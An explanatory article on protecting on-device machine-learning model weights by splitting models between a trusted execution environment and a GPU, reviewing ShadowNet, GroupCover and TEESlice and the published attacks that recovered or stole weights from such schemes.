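# Splitting AI models between a trusted execution environment and a GPU to protect their weights: ShadowNet and TEESlice

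## Why a model is split between a TEE and a GPU

Splitting a machine-learning model between a trusted execution environment (TEE) and an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) is a way to protect its weights when it runs on a device its developer does not control. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's answers. Anyone who has them and knows the model's layout can run the model without paying for the data, labour and computing time used to create it. A small part of the model runs in the TEE, an area of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. The rest runs on the GPU, which does the arithmetic much faster but whose memory and computations the device's owner can observe.

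A partition scheme is a rule for which parts of a model run in the TEE and which run on the GPU. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes one that keeps nearly all the weights outside the TEE in disguised form. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that ShadowNet and four other schemes all leaked when attacked, and proposes a replacement called TEESlice. The two papers appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023 and 2024, respectively.

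### Weights on other people's devices

Many phone apps that recognise faces or read bank cards include their own model. Running the model on the phone keeps the user's pictures off the network, works without a connection and avoids the delay of contacting a server. But this also puts a copy of the model on every customer's device.

The ShadowNet paper's evidence of the problem comes from a survey of Android apps by several of the same researchers. For *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 apps from one American and two Chinese app stores and identified 1,468 that contained models. In 602 of these, or 41%, the model files were in plaintext, so anyone could steal them by downloading and unpacking the app. The 41% is a share of apps, though the ShadowNet paper repeats it as a share of models. Of the 6,522 models counted, 4,254, or 65%, had no protection (the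 survey prints 77%). All these figures date from 2020, and only encryption counted as protection.

Encrypting the file does not solve the problem, because the app has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, and the phone's owner can read the app's memory. The survey team tested this with a deliberately simple tool. It ran each app on the team's own phone and intercepted the calls that free memory, since by then the whole model has been decrypted into the buffer. The tool then searched the buffer for layer names such as "conv1" and "relu". It recovered 18 distinct models used by 347 apps. A few developers had encrypted their files several times, but the tool still recovered their models in plaintext.

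*SoK*, a survey of model extraction on devices (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), describes how attackers switch methods when a defense blocks them. An attacker first unpacks the app. If the developer has encrypted the model file, the attacker reads memory instead. If the model runs in a TEE, the attacker watches the traffic between the TEE and the rest of the machine. If that traffic is useless, the attacker can still query the model and learn from its answers. Splitting a model between a TEE and a GPU prevents the attacker from reading whatever the TEE holds in memory, but it creates a lot of traffic to watch.

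### What a TEE offers and where it falls short

Most of this research uses one of two TEEs. Intel's SGX, for desktop and server processors, creates protected areas called enclaves. Arm's TrustZone, common in phones, divides the processor into a "Secure World" and a "Normal World", and the ordinary operating system runs only in the Normal World. A TEE can also support remote attestation, in which it signs the code it has loaded and the developer checks the signature before releasing a decryption key. The developer can therefore ship an encrypted model that only the TEE can decrypt.

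A model is split when it is too large to fit in the TEE or would run too slowly there. Designers built mobile TEEs for small jobs, such as managing encryption keys, so memory is limited. On the development board that Sun and colleagues used for ShadowNet, trusted applications had 14 MB available, but one of the test models, ResNet-404, took up 28 MB. Running a model also takes more memory than storing it. MiniVGG, a 20 MB model, needed at least 44 MB to run. The limit is partly configurable. The team raised the board's reserved secure memory from 16 to 64 MB with a few lines of code, but this left less memory for the ordinary system.

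Speed is the harder obstacle to overcome. Zhang and colleagues cite a slowdown of up to 50 times for a model run entirely in a TEE. That figure comes from *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), which compared an SGX enclave with a GPU on desktop hardware of the time. Zhang and colleagues' own desktop test, with an Intel Core i7-8700 and a GTX 1080 graphics card, found a gap of about 37 to 76 times, depending on the model. GPUs can help much less on mobile hardware. The GPU on ShadowNet's board roughly doubled the speed of ordinary inference, and *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a later partition scheme for mobile devices, found that some layers ran faster inside the TEE than when disguised and offloaded. The 50-fold figure therefore applies to a PC with a discrete graphics card, and the case for splitting is weaker on devices with a weak GPU.

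One could instead bring the GPU under the TEE's protection. A GPU TEE, a GPU with its own protected environment, does this in hardware, but the mobile TEEs in these studies did not protect the GPU. *ASGARD* (2025), which presents a design for protecting whole models on devices, notes that earlier whole-model systems either ran on the CPU alone or required substantial changes to closed-source software before they could use an accelerator. Running a whole model in the TEE also adds code there, and every line could contain an exploitable mistake. TensorFlow Lite, the usual software for running models on phones, has tens of thousands of lines, while ShadowNet's trusted application has 2,100.

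### Linear and non-linear layers

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a linear layer, every output is a weighted sum of inputs. Convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across an image, are linear, and so are fully connected layers, which connect every input to every output. Non-linear layers sit between the linear ones. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without non-linear layers, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single linear layer, however many layers it had.

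Linear layers need far more computation and memory than non-linear ones. In MobileNet, a network designed for phones, Sun and colleagues found that the linear layers accounted for around 95% of the weights and 99% of the running time. Tramèr and Boneh found that the non-linear steps of VGG16, a larger image classifier, made up about 1.5% of the computation on a single processor thread. Running the linear layers on the untrusted GPU, which is called offloading, therefore relieves the TEE of nearly all the computation and memory use.

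Linear layers are also easier to offload safely. If *g* is linear, then *g*(*a* + *b*) = *g*(*a*) + *g*(*b*), so a TEE can add something to the input beforehand and subtract its effect from the output afterwards. ReLU does not have this property. Applied to −3 and 5 separately, it gives 0 and 5, which add up to 5, but applied to their sum, it gives 2. Protecting the weights is still difficult because the layers best suited to the GPU are also the ones that hold them.

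### The attacker, and the standard of success

Zhang and colleagues judge all the schemes against one threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. The attacker owns the device and controls everything on it, including the operating system and the GPU, except the TEE. He knows how the scheme works and can infer the model's architecture, or an equivalent one, from the offloaded part and the model's answers. He can query the model, but with fewer examples than 1% of its training data. Each answer is only a label, such as "cat", with no confidence score. To check this assumption, the team examined 24 popular Android apps, and all of them returned only labels.

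This threat model assumes that the TEE itself is secure. Sun and colleagues assume in their proof for ShadowNet that it is "perfectly secure". Both papers exclude side channels, which are indirect traces, such as timing, power use or patterns of memory access, that an attacker can sometimes use to infer what a protected program is doing. Excluding them simplifies the analysis, but Tramèr and Boneh noted as early as 2018 that researchers had mounted several side-channel attacks on SGX. A scheme that is secure under these assumptions adds no new leak by splitting the model, but it still has every weakness of the TEE it runs on.

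The tests are two attacks, model stealing and membership inference. In model stealing, the attacker sends inputs to the protected model, records its outputs and trains a surrogate model on the pairs to reproduce its behaviour. The attack's success is measured by the surrogate's accuracy on the original task. In membership inference, the attacker tries to work out whether a given example was in the training data. For a health-monitoring model, a correct guess could reveal that a particular person's records were used to train it. With equal numbers of members and non-members, blind guessing is right half the time.

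An attacker can query the model under any partition scheme, so the standard for judging a scheme is the black-box baseline, in which the whole model sits in the TEE and the attacker sees only its outputs. An attacker can still use those outputs to steal some of the model, but only slowly and inaccurately. Zhang and colleagues treat this baseline as the best protection that any split can achieve. A scheme succeeds if the offloaded part gives the attacker no advantage over the baseline.

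The standard is hard to meet because developers seldom train a model from scratch. They usually fine-tune a public base model, continuing its training on their private data. An attacker can download the same base model and copy into it the weights he finds on the GPU. He keeps the public weights wherever the TEE hides the private ones, and starts model stealing from this combined model instead of from the public model alone. Hiding a layer may therefore give little protection if the public version of that layer is a good substitute.

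### Hiding a value with a one-time pad

The attacker also sees the numbers that pass between the TEE and the GPU. The standard way to hide them is a one-time pad, which adds a fresh random number to each value so that the sum reveals nothing about the value. The arithmetic is modular, which means that each operation keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number.

Take a layer with a single weight, *g*(*x*) = 2*x*, a secret input of 5 and a modulus of 11.

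1. The TEE draws a random pad between 0 and 10, say 9. It adds the pad to the input and gets 14, which leaves 3 modulo 11. It sends 3 to the GPU.
2. The GPU doubles 3 and returns 6.
3. The TEE subtracts the pad's own contribution, *g*(9) = 18. The result is −12, which equals 10 modulo 11, the correct value of 2 × 5.

The GPU's owner learns nothing about the input from the 3, because every input from 0 to 10 has exactly one pad that turns it into 3, and all the pads were equally likely. In general, for an input *h* and a pad *r*, the TEE recovers *g*(*h*) as *g*(*h* + *r*) − *g*(*r*).

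The method requires a new pad for each input, because subtracting two inputs masked with the same pad cancels it and exposes the difference between them. The modulus must also exceed any value the network produces. With a modulus of 11, for example, an input of 6 would give 1 instead of 12. Real systems round decimals to whole numbers and use a large prime as the modulus, such as Slalom's 2<sup>24</sup> − 3. Finally, the TEE or the developer must compute *g*(*r*) in advance. This takes as much work as the layer itself, but doing it early leaves less to compute while the user waits for an answer.

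Tramèr and Boneh built Slalom on this idea. Their TEE masked the input to each linear layer and sent it to the GPU. It then unmasked the result, checked it for errors or tampering with a quick randomised test, and applied the non-linear step. Because the data returned to the TEE after every layer, one pass through VGG16 moved more than 50 MB between the two processors. The networks still ran 4 to 11 times faster than they did wholly inside SGX.

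Slalom protects private data that a customer sends to a server whose operator may already know the model, so it does not hide the weights from the GPU. In the example above, the pad conceals the 5, but the GPU needs the weight, 2, to do the doubling. On a customer's device, the owner supplies the input and the weights are the secret. Pads cannot protect a weight that the GPU has to use, but they are still useful there because an owner who saw 5 enter a hidden layer and 10 leave it could solve for the weight.

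### Five ways of splitting

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 systems from 2018 to 2023. They excluded five, including Slalom, because these needed two TEEs, lost too much accuracy or did not defend against model stealing. They sorted the other ten into five groups and attacked one from each.

- DarkneTZ keeps the deep layers, those nearest the output, in the TEE; in the tests this meant the last layer alone.
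- Serdab keeps the shallow layers, those nearest the input, and in the tests the first four.
- Magnitude, a scheme from 2022, keeps the weights with the largest absolute values, 1% of the total, together with the ReLU layers.
- SOTER keeps a random selection of layers, 20% in the tests, and multiplies the weights of the others by secret numbers before offloading them.
- ShadowNet keeps every non-linear layer and offloads all the linear ones after obfuscation, a secret and cheaply reversible change to their weights.

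Not all of these schemes were designed to meet the black-box baseline. *Serdab* (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020) aims to protect home-camera footage from the company whose servers analyse it. It shields the first layers because the output of an early layer still resembles the original picture. *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) notes that Serdab does not aim at model confidentiality. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) does defend against a hostile device owner, but chiefly one attempting membership inference. It shields the last layers because they retain the most about individual training examples. Hiding the output layer alone made the attacks tested no better than random guessing and added 3% to the running time. A poor result for Serdab against model stealing therefore does not refute the paper, but it is a reason for caution about using the scheme to protect weights.

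DarkneTZ, Serdab and Magnitude leave most of the trained weights readable on the GPU, so they protect against theft only if those weights are of little use without the ones kept in the TEE. An attacker who has the public base model can try to replace the missing weights with weights from that model. SOTER and ShadowNet disguise the weights they offload to the GPU, so their security depends on whether the attacker can undo the disguise.

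## ShadowNet: its design, its proof and how its weights were recovered

Sun and colleagues designed ShadowNet for convolutional networks. In a convolutional layer, each small grid of weights, called a kernel, produces one channel of the layer's output. Before the developer ships the model, a conversion tool changes every kernel. At run time the GPU computes with the changed kernels, and the TEE corrects the results.

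### Disguising the kernels

ShadowNet disguises a kernel *w* by multiplying it by a secret random number λ and adding a mask *f*, a block of random numbers of the same shape. The GPU receives λ*w* + *f*. With *w* = (1, 2), λ = 3 and *f* = (5, 1), the disguised kernel is 3 × (1, 2) + (5, 1) = (8, 7). For the input (1, 1), the computation runs as follows.

1. The GPU multiplies each input by the matching weight, adds the products and returns 8 + 7 = 15.
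2. The mask's contribution is 5 + 1 = 6. The TEE subtracts it from 15 and gets 9.
3. The TEE divides 9 by λ and gets 3, which is what the original kernel would have produced.

The real system uses the same modulus as Slalom, 2<sup>24</sup> − 3. Dividing by λ then means multiplying by its inverse, the number whose product with λ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the modulus.

Step 2 is difficult because the TEE has to work out what the mask contributed. If every kernel had its own secret mask, the TEE would itself have to apply all the masks to the input, which takes as much work as the original layer. Zhou, Li and colleagues call this kind of mask "self-defeating" in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026).

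ShadowNet gives this work to the GPU as well. The tool places the bare masks among the disguised kernels and shuffles the whole list. The GPU receives no labels showing which entries are masks. It applies every entry to the input, so it returns the 6 along with the 15. The TEE stores the order of the list, the values of λ and a record of which mask belongs to which kernel.

Every mask in the list gives the GPU another convolution to compute, so ShadowNet uses few masks. The obfuscation ratio is the length of the released list divided by the number of original kernels. In the paper's example, a ratio of 1.2 turns 64 kernels into 76. The 12 masks are shared among 64 kernels, so each mask is used for more than five kernels on average.

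ShadowNet gives less protection to depthwise convolutions, which apply one kernel to each input channel. MobileNet uses them heavily. ShadowNet multiplies each kernel by a random number and shuffles the order, but adds no mask.

ShadowNet also hides the inputs to hidden layers with one-time pads, as Slalom does. It doesn't hide the first layer's input or the last layer's output, since the device's owner already knows both.

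### The prototype

Sun and colleagues built ShadowNet into TensorFlow Lite and ran five image networks on a HiKey960, a development board with a phone processor. They set the obfuscation ratio to 1.2. Inference on the protected models took 1.6 to 2.6 times as long as on the originals. The table gives the added time when both versions run on the CPU, and its last column gives the time ShadowNet saved by using the GPU.

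| Network | Added time | Increase | Saved by the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 252 ms | 1.6× | 15 ms (4%) |
| ResNet-44 | 30 ms | 1.1× | 5 ms (9%) |
| MiniVGG | 5 ms | 0.6× | 1 ms (8%) |
| ResNet-404 | 281 ms | 1.5× | 8 ms (2%) |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 451 ms | 0.7× | 30 ms (3%) |

ShadowNet is designed to let protected models use the GPU, but on this board the GPU cut their running time by only 2 to 9%. One reason is that ShadowNet interrupts the GPU after every linear layer to return to the TEE. The original models ran about twice as fast with the GPU as without it, so the protected MobileNet was about five times slower than the original when both used the GPU.

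The one-time pads account for most of MobileNet's delay. ShadowNet adds 37 MB of data for this network, more than twice the size of the model, and nearly all of it is pads. Loading this data takes about 200 of the 252 extra milliseconds. Sun and colleagues also needed 97 seconds to generate pads for 100 MobileNet inferences, or about one second each, which they count as offline work. Their demonstration app classified 2.5 images per second, so in continuous use it would consume pads faster than Sun and colleagues generated them.

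The other drawbacks were small. Rounding the weights to whole numbers reduced accuracy by about 1%. ShadowNet's version of MobileNet gave the same top answer as the original on 88% of images, and its versions of the other networks did so on 94 to 98%. Where the MobileNet versions differed, it was mostly on images that the original also got wrong. ShadowNet adds 2,100 lines of code to the TEE, of which fewer than 200 implement its new operations.

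### The theorem and the conjecture

Sun and colleagues aimed for black-box protection but allowed an attacker to learn some facts about the model's architecture. Their proof uses a "feasible set" of every original layer that could have produced the disguised one. To construct a member, one guesses which entries in the released list are masks and what order the others belong in. One then subtracts a guessed mask from each remaining entry and multiplies the result by any number.

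Theorem 1 concerns an attacker who sees everything outside the TEE: the model's input and output, the disguised weights and the padded inputs to the hidden layers. For any two members *W*′ and *W*″ of a layer's feasible set, it states that

Pr[*W* = *W*′ | view] = Pr[*W* = *W*″ | view],

where *W* is the true layer and "view" is all that the attacker sees. Every candidate is equally likely. For the smallest layer in the tests, with 16 kernels, Sun and colleagues put the number of candidates at about 2<sup>268</sup>. That looks like an underestimate, since the 16 values of λ alone allow about 2<sup>384</sup> combinations, but nobody could try them all in either case. The designers liken the obfuscation ratio to the length of a cryptographic key, because a higher ratio makes the feasible set larger.

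From the theorem, ShadowNet's designers derive Conjecture 1, that stealing a protected model takes about as many queries as a black-box attack. The pads change with every inference, so an attacker cannot collect equations and solve them for the weights. The attacker must instead train a surrogate on the model's outputs, and the designers argue that the disguised weights will not help with this because the feasible set is so large.

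They tested the conjecture on a four-layer network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. Their simulated attacker copied the disguised weights into a network of the same design, froze them and trained the other layers on the victim model's answers to 10,000 queries. The resulting surrogate reached 31.1% accuracy, against 81.6% for the victim. An attack that ignored the disguised weights reached 36.6%, and one that replaced them with random numbers reached 36.2%. With MixMatch, a stronger attack that also learns from unlabelled images, the surrogate reached 92.3% with the disguised weights and 95.8% without them, against 98.1% for the victim.

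These results show that the disguised weights are useless to someone who runs them as they are. But the simulated attacker never tried to remove the disguise, had no public base model to compare the weights with, and could learn the TEE's correction only through training. Sun and colleagues argue that this is hard because a block with 1,984 trainable values in the original has 5,120 in the attacker's version. The correction is much simpler than that number suggests, since each output depends on just one kernel, one mask and one value of λ, which an attacker can search for directly.

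### What the proof leaves out

The full proof, in Appendix B of the ShadowNet paper, first shows that the pads hide the inputs to the hidden layers, and then that the model's input and output are not enough to solve for the weights. Sun and colleagues say that the candidates' equal probabilities follow "from our construction of the feasible set", but the construction establishes only that every candidate is compatible with what the GPU holds. By Bayes' rule, a candidate's probability also depends on how likely it was before the attacker saw the GPU's contents. The theorem therefore holds only for an attacker who initially considers all the candidates equally likely, a condition that the paper does not state.

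In the small example, the modulus is 11 and the attacker sees the entries (8, 7) and (5, 1). Their difference is (3, 6), which is λ*w* for some unknown λ. The ten possible values of λ give ten candidates for the kernel: (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6), (4, 8), (5, 10), (6, 1), (7, 3), (8, 5), (9, 7) and (10, 9). Under the theorem, each has a probability of one in ten. But if the public base model has (1, 2) in the same place, the first candidate is by far the best guess, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little.

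A public base model is therefore enough to break the theorem's guarantee, and the attacker has one in the threat model that Zhang and colleagues use. Even without a base model, the candidates would not be equally likely, because trained weights cluster near zero, while most candidates in the feasible set contain numbers scattered across the whole range of the modulus.

### Removing the masks and restoring the order

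Zhang and colleagues use both facts in a four-step attack, described in Appendix F of their paper. Mask values are far more spread out than trained weights, so the variance of a block of numbers shows whether it still contains a mask.

1. The attacker subtracts every entry in the released list from every other. A list of 76 gives 5,700 differences.
2. He keeps the differences with a variance below 0.01. In these, both entries contained the same mask, and the subtraction cancelled it. If one entry was the bare mask, the difference is an original kernel. If both were disguised kernels, it is the difference between two originals, and he discards it as redundant.
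3. He compares each recovered kernel with all the kernels in the same layer of the public base model and gives it the position of the closest one.
4. He trains the reassembled model on answers obtained by querying the victim.

The first two steps need no public model. They work because ShadowNet releases its masks alongside the kernels that use them, so an attacker can expose each kernel with one subtraction. Zhang and colleagues report that this recovers the values of all the kernels in a layer, but not their order. They then used the public model to put more than 95% of the kernels in the right position. After the final training, their surrogate of ResNet34, an image classifier, reached 91.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10, practically the same as with no protection.

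The order of the kernels matters because ShadowNet shuffles each layer separately, while the next layer needs its input channels in their original order. For a model trained from scratch, the attacker would still have the kernels' values but no public version to compare them with, and would need another way to sort them.

Zhang and colleagues describe ShadowNet without the multiplication by λ. With it, the subtraction in step 2 yields λ*w* instead of *w*. In modular arithmetic λ*w* can look as random as a mask, so the variance test as described would fail. But λ is a single number with fewer than 17 million possible values, and the attacker can try them all. ShadowNet's rounding turns weights into small numbers (0.1 becomes 26, for example), so a correct guess produces a kernel made up entirely of small numbers, which a wrong guess will almost never do.

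For the layer with 16 kernels, this search takes about six billion trials, a modest job for a computer. The attacker can check each kernel separately, so he doesn't need to search all 2<sup>268</sup> combinations. Some ambiguity would remain, since twice the true kernel, or its negative, also consists of small numbers, but comparison with the public model could resolve that. The same search should work on the depthwise kernels, which have no mask to subtract. This attack is inferred from the published design and has not been tested, but it suggests that λ adds little protection.

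Raising the obfuscation ratio would not help much either. With a ratio of 2, the list for 64 kernels would have 128 entries and 16,256 differences, about three times as many as before. Doubling the number of entries only quadruples the pairs an attacker has to check, whereas each extra bit in a good cryptographic key doubles the attacker's work. In the prototype, model size and inference time grew in proportion to the ratio, so the developer's overhead would grow almost as fast as the attacker's work.

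### GroupCover's attack and repair

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *GroupCover* that a weakness across existing TEE-based obfuscation schemes, which they call the "fragility of randomness", let them recover about 97% of a protected model. The result supports the attack on ShadowNet but is not fully independent of it because Ziqi Zhang, first author of *No Privacy Left Outside*, also worked on *GroupCover*.

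*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) explains how the attack uses a public model. Fine-tuned weights keep a high cosine similarity to the public weights they started from. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitudes, so multiplying a kernel by a positive number doesn't change the similarity. An attacker can therefore match a scaled kernel to its public counterpart and work out the scale.

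GroupCover's repair adds more randomness and uses the weights to mask one another. In simplified form, the GPU receives mixtures of several kernels, and only the TEE knows the proportions. Suppose the kernels are *a* = (1, 2) and *b* = (4, 1), and the GPU receives 2*a* + 3*b* = (14, 7) and *a* + 2*b* = (9, 4). For the input (1, 1), the GPU returns 21 and 13. The TEE then recovers the correct outputs, 2 × 21 − 3 × 13 = 3 for *a* and 2 × 13 − 21 = 5 for *b*. Because the kernels serve as the masks, the GPU receives no bare mask that an attacker could subtract, and neither mixture corresponds to a single kernel in the public model.

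In their own experiments, the GroupCover team found security comparable to the black-box baseline, with 19% overhead relative to an unprotected model. Zheng and colleagues found similar security but higher overhead, with GroupCover processing 44% fewer images per second than their baseline system. Their attacker's accuracy averaged 1.14 times the black-box baseline against GroupCover, compared with 1.95 times against ShadowNet and 2.60 times with no protection. These figures need caution because Zheng and colleagues propose a competing scheme and their paper is visibly unfinished, with a placeholder for a missing number in its abstract.

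GroupCover also shares one of ShadowNet's drawbacks. It keeps the non-linear layers in the TEE, and *Amulet* (2025), which presents another on-device scheme, notes that exchanges with the TEE therefore increase with the number of layers.

Newer attacks have not settled whether GroupCover is secure. Collapse, an attack that Zhou and colleagues published in 2026, targets the kinds of weight changes used in seven schemes, which do not include GroupCover or ShadowNet. Those seven schemes may rescale, reorder or partly mask the columns of a weight matrix but never mix them, so each column is an altered copy of one original column, and Collapse relies on this. Mixing the columns removes that one-to-one match, and Zhou and colleagues use mixing in the defence they propose. However, they tested the defence only against the existing version of Collapse and do not claim that it would withstand an attack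 designed for mixed weights.

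## Zhang et al.'s attack tests and the design of TEESlice

Zhang and colleagues attacked five schemes: ShadowNet, SOTER, Magnitude, DarkneTZ and Serdab. They configured each scheme as its paper describes.

### The attack tests

The team fine-tuned three public image classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, on four datasets, producing 12 models to protect. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. STL-10 also has 10 classes, and UTKFace contains photographs of faces, which the models sorted into four racial groups.

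In each attack, the attacker took a public base model and filled in the weights he could read on the GPU or, for ShadowNet, had recovered from it. He then trained this surrogate model on the protected model's answers, which the query limit kept to fewer than 500 for CIFAR-10. For membership inference, a second classifier used the trained surrogate's confidence about an example to predict whether that example was in the protected model's training data.

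In the table, relative accuracy is the surrogate's accuracy divided by its accuracy under the black-box baseline, averaged over the 12 models. The last column shows one of these models, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Protection | Relative accuracy | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.28 | 95.9% |
| ShadowNet | 4.28 | 91.6% |
| Serdab | 4.03 | 93.9% |
| DarkneTZ | 3.92 | 87.6% |
| Magnitude | 3.91 | 89.9% |
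| SOTER | 3.76 | 92.6% |
| TEESlice | 1.23 | 31.4% |
| Whole model in the TEE | 1.00 | 19.9% |

None of the five existing schemes came close to the baseline. The averages are useful for comparing schemes but mean little on their own, because the ratio depends on how hard the task is. UTKFace has only four classes, so the black-box attacker reached 45 to 49% accuracy, and even a perfect theft could only about double that. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the same theft multiplied the attacker's accuracy by more than six.

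ShadowNet's figure also appears to be wrong. Its 12 results in the paper average 3.98, not the printed 4.28, while the printed averages for the other four schemes match their results. Most of the difference between ShadowNet and no protection comes from two AlexNet models, on which the attack worked less well. On the other ten, the stolen copy came within five percentage points of the original. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, added ResNet34 and VGG19 to make 20 models. ShadowNet had the weakest average protection over all 20, whether its score is the printed 4.56 or the 4.39 calculated from the individual results.

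The attacker's average accuracy at membership inference, where random guessing is right half the time, ranged from 58% against SOTER to 70% against ShadowNet. ShadowNet was no better than having no protection. The attacker reached 64% against DarkneTZ by training a replacement for the hidden layer, although DarkneTZ's designers had found such attacks no better than guessing.

### Why shielding more layers is no easy repair

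The obvious repair is to move more of the model into the TEE. Zhang and colleagues tested this for every scheme except ShadowNet, which has no such setting. They enlarged the protected part step by step, repeated the attacks each time and looked for the cheapest configuration *C* that satisfied

|risk(*C*) − risk(whole model in the TEE)| < Δ,

where risk is the attack's success and Δ is the difference the developer will tolerate. They measured cost as the share of the model's arithmetic done in the TEE, and confirmed on SGX that running time rises with this share.

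To stop model stealing, the TEE had to run an average of 82% of the computation when it held the layers nearest the output, as in DarkneTZ. The average was 91% when it held the largest weights, as in Magnitude, and 95% when it held either the layers nearest the input, as in Serdab, or a random selection, as in SOTER. In 35 of the 48 combinations of scheme, network and dataset, the TEE had to hold the whole model. The search was coarse (the settings tested for SOTER went from 70% to 90% and then 100%), so the true minimum may sometimes be a little lower. Stopping membership inference required running less of the computation in the TEE, at 17% for DarkneTZ's approach.

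The amount of protection needed was also hard to predict. With DarkneTZ's approach, AlexNet needed full protection when trained on CIFAR-10 but only 39% when trained on STL-10. Developers therefore cannot assume that a setting that is safe for one model will be safe for another. They would have to attack every new model at many settings, and even then they would know only that the chosen setting stops the attacks they tried.

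Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to developers training the model first and splitting it afterwards. Fine-tuning on private data changes weights throughout the network, so every part that goes to the GPU carries some private information, and no choice of layers can separate the private weights from the public ones.

This diagnosis fits the schemes that leave trained weights readable, but it does not show that training a model before splitting it always fails. GroupCover disguises an already trained model, and it came close to the baseline in its designers' tests. The security of such a scheme depends on the strength of its disguise, whereas Zhang and colleagues wanted to offload only parts that needed no disguise.

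### Training the private part separately

TEESlice reverses the order by splitting the model before training on private data. The developer proceeds as follows.

1. He takes a public base model as the backbone and leaves its weights unchanged from then on. The tests used ResNet18.
2. He adds private slices, small layers that run alongside the backbone. Each takes the output of one backbone layer and adds to the input of another a short distance further on. A slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it accompanies.
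3. He trains the slices on the private data, together with an importance score for each slice. The score multiplies the slice's output, so a slice with a score near zero has almost no effect. The training penalises complexity as well as wrong answers.
4. He deletes every slice with a score below 0.05 and then prunes in rounds. If the model is still accurate enough, he saves it, deletes the slices with the lowest scores and retrains the rest. If not, he retrains without deleting anything. The last saved model is the one he ships.

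The sliced model is "accurate enough" if its accuracy is more than (1 − δ) times that of an ordinary fine-tuned model, with δ set to 1%. If the ordinary model scores 90%, the sliced one must score above 89.1%. Training the slices takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning, but the developer also needs to know the ordinary model's accuracy to set the target.

The first three steps come largely from NetTailor, an earlier training method that was not meant for security and produced too many slices for a TEE. Zhang and colleagues added the pruning rounds and the protection for data passing to the GPU. An earlier scheme, eNNclave, also combined a public backbone with a private part, but confined the private part to the last layer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, eNNclave's accuracy fell by an average of 34%.

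Pruning affects speed and accuracy but not secrecy, because every remaining slice runs in the TEE. The developer no longer has to attack his own model to find a safe configuration and can remove slices until accuracy suffers.

### Running the model and checking the GPU

At run time, the TEE holds the slices and the backbone's non-linear layers, while the GPU holds the backbone's linear layers. The TEE rounds each linear layer's input to 8-bit whole numbers and hides it with a one-time pad, as in Slalom. After the non-linear step, the TEE adds the output of any slice that joins at that point.

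The pads are needed even though the GPU's weights are public, because without them the device's owner could see what enters and leaves a slice. Li and colleagues point out that the owner could use such input-output pairs to train a copy of a hidden part, even one too complicated to solve for directly.

Zhang and colleagues state that any prime modulus above 2<sup>8</sup> is large enough for this. That bound covers the 8-bit inputs but not a layer's outputs, which can be far larger.

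The owner also controls the GPU and can make it return false results. Li and colleagues describe an attack in which he alters the results slightly and watches how the TEE's responses change, gradually inferring what it hides. TEESlice guards against this with Freivalds' algorithm, the randomised test that Slalom also used. Let *W* be the layer's weight matrix, *h* the input sent to the GPU and *y* the result it returns, which should equal *h*<sup>T</sup>*W*. The TEE picks a secret random vector *s*, computes *Ws* in advance and checks that

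*y*<sup>T</sup>*s* = *h*<sup>T</sup>(*Ws*).

Suppose *W* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *h* is (1, 1). The correct result is (4, 6). With *s* = (2, 5), *Ws* is (12, 26).

- For the correct result, the left side is 4 × 2 + 6 × 5 = 38 and the right side is 12 + 26 = 38.
- If the GPU returns (4, 7), the left side becomes 43 and the check fails.

A false result can pass the check by luck. In this example, (9, 4) would also give 38. But the owner does not know *s*, and with a modulus of Slalom's size, a false result has about a 1 in 17 million chance of passing. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, the check takes 2,000 multiplications, compared with a million to compute the result. TEESlice can run the check periodically, but a false result may then go unnoticed between checks.

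### Results

TEESlice kept an average of 4.95% of the computation in the TEE. The share ranged from 0.34% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 to 12.48% for AlexNet on two datasets. Across the 20 models in the extended study, the average was 3.44%. Membership inference attacks on TEESlice did no better than guessing.

Model stealing was still 1.23 times as accurate as under the baseline, or 1.32 times over the 20 models. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 31% against TEESlice and 15% against the baseline. Leaked weights probably don't explain the gap, since the GPU holds only public weights. The attacker started from a different network in each test, and with so few queries the results were uneven. For four of the 12 models, the attacker did worse against TEESlice than against the baseline. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker the same choice of starting networks in both tests and between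 50 and 30,000 queries, they found no statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.81).

Excluding AlexNet, accuracy fell by an average of 0.34% relative to ordinary fine-tuned models. AlexNet mostly gained accuracy because ResNet18 is a stronger network. But ResNet18's own accuracy fell from 79.94% to 76.79% on CIFAR-100, a relative loss of almost 4%, and by more than 1% on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The pruning procedure as described should have rejected all three ResNet18 models.

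On a desktop PC, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images per second, on average 18.37 times as many as SGX did running the whole model. VGG16 raises that average considerably, because its speed-up was 27 to 47 times, compared with about 6 to 13 times for AlexNet and ResNet18. SGX runs VGG16 at only 1.55 images per second. TEESlice replaced VGG16 with a model built on ResNet18, which SGX can run whole at 7.67 images per second. The VGG16 replacements were only about 5.5 to 9.5 times faster than ResNet18 in SGX.

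An unprotected GPU was faster still, at 103 to 495 images per second. A better GPU would do little to speed up TEESlice, because the GPU's work took only 3% of the running time. The slices took 40%, moving data 36% and the non-linear layers 21%.

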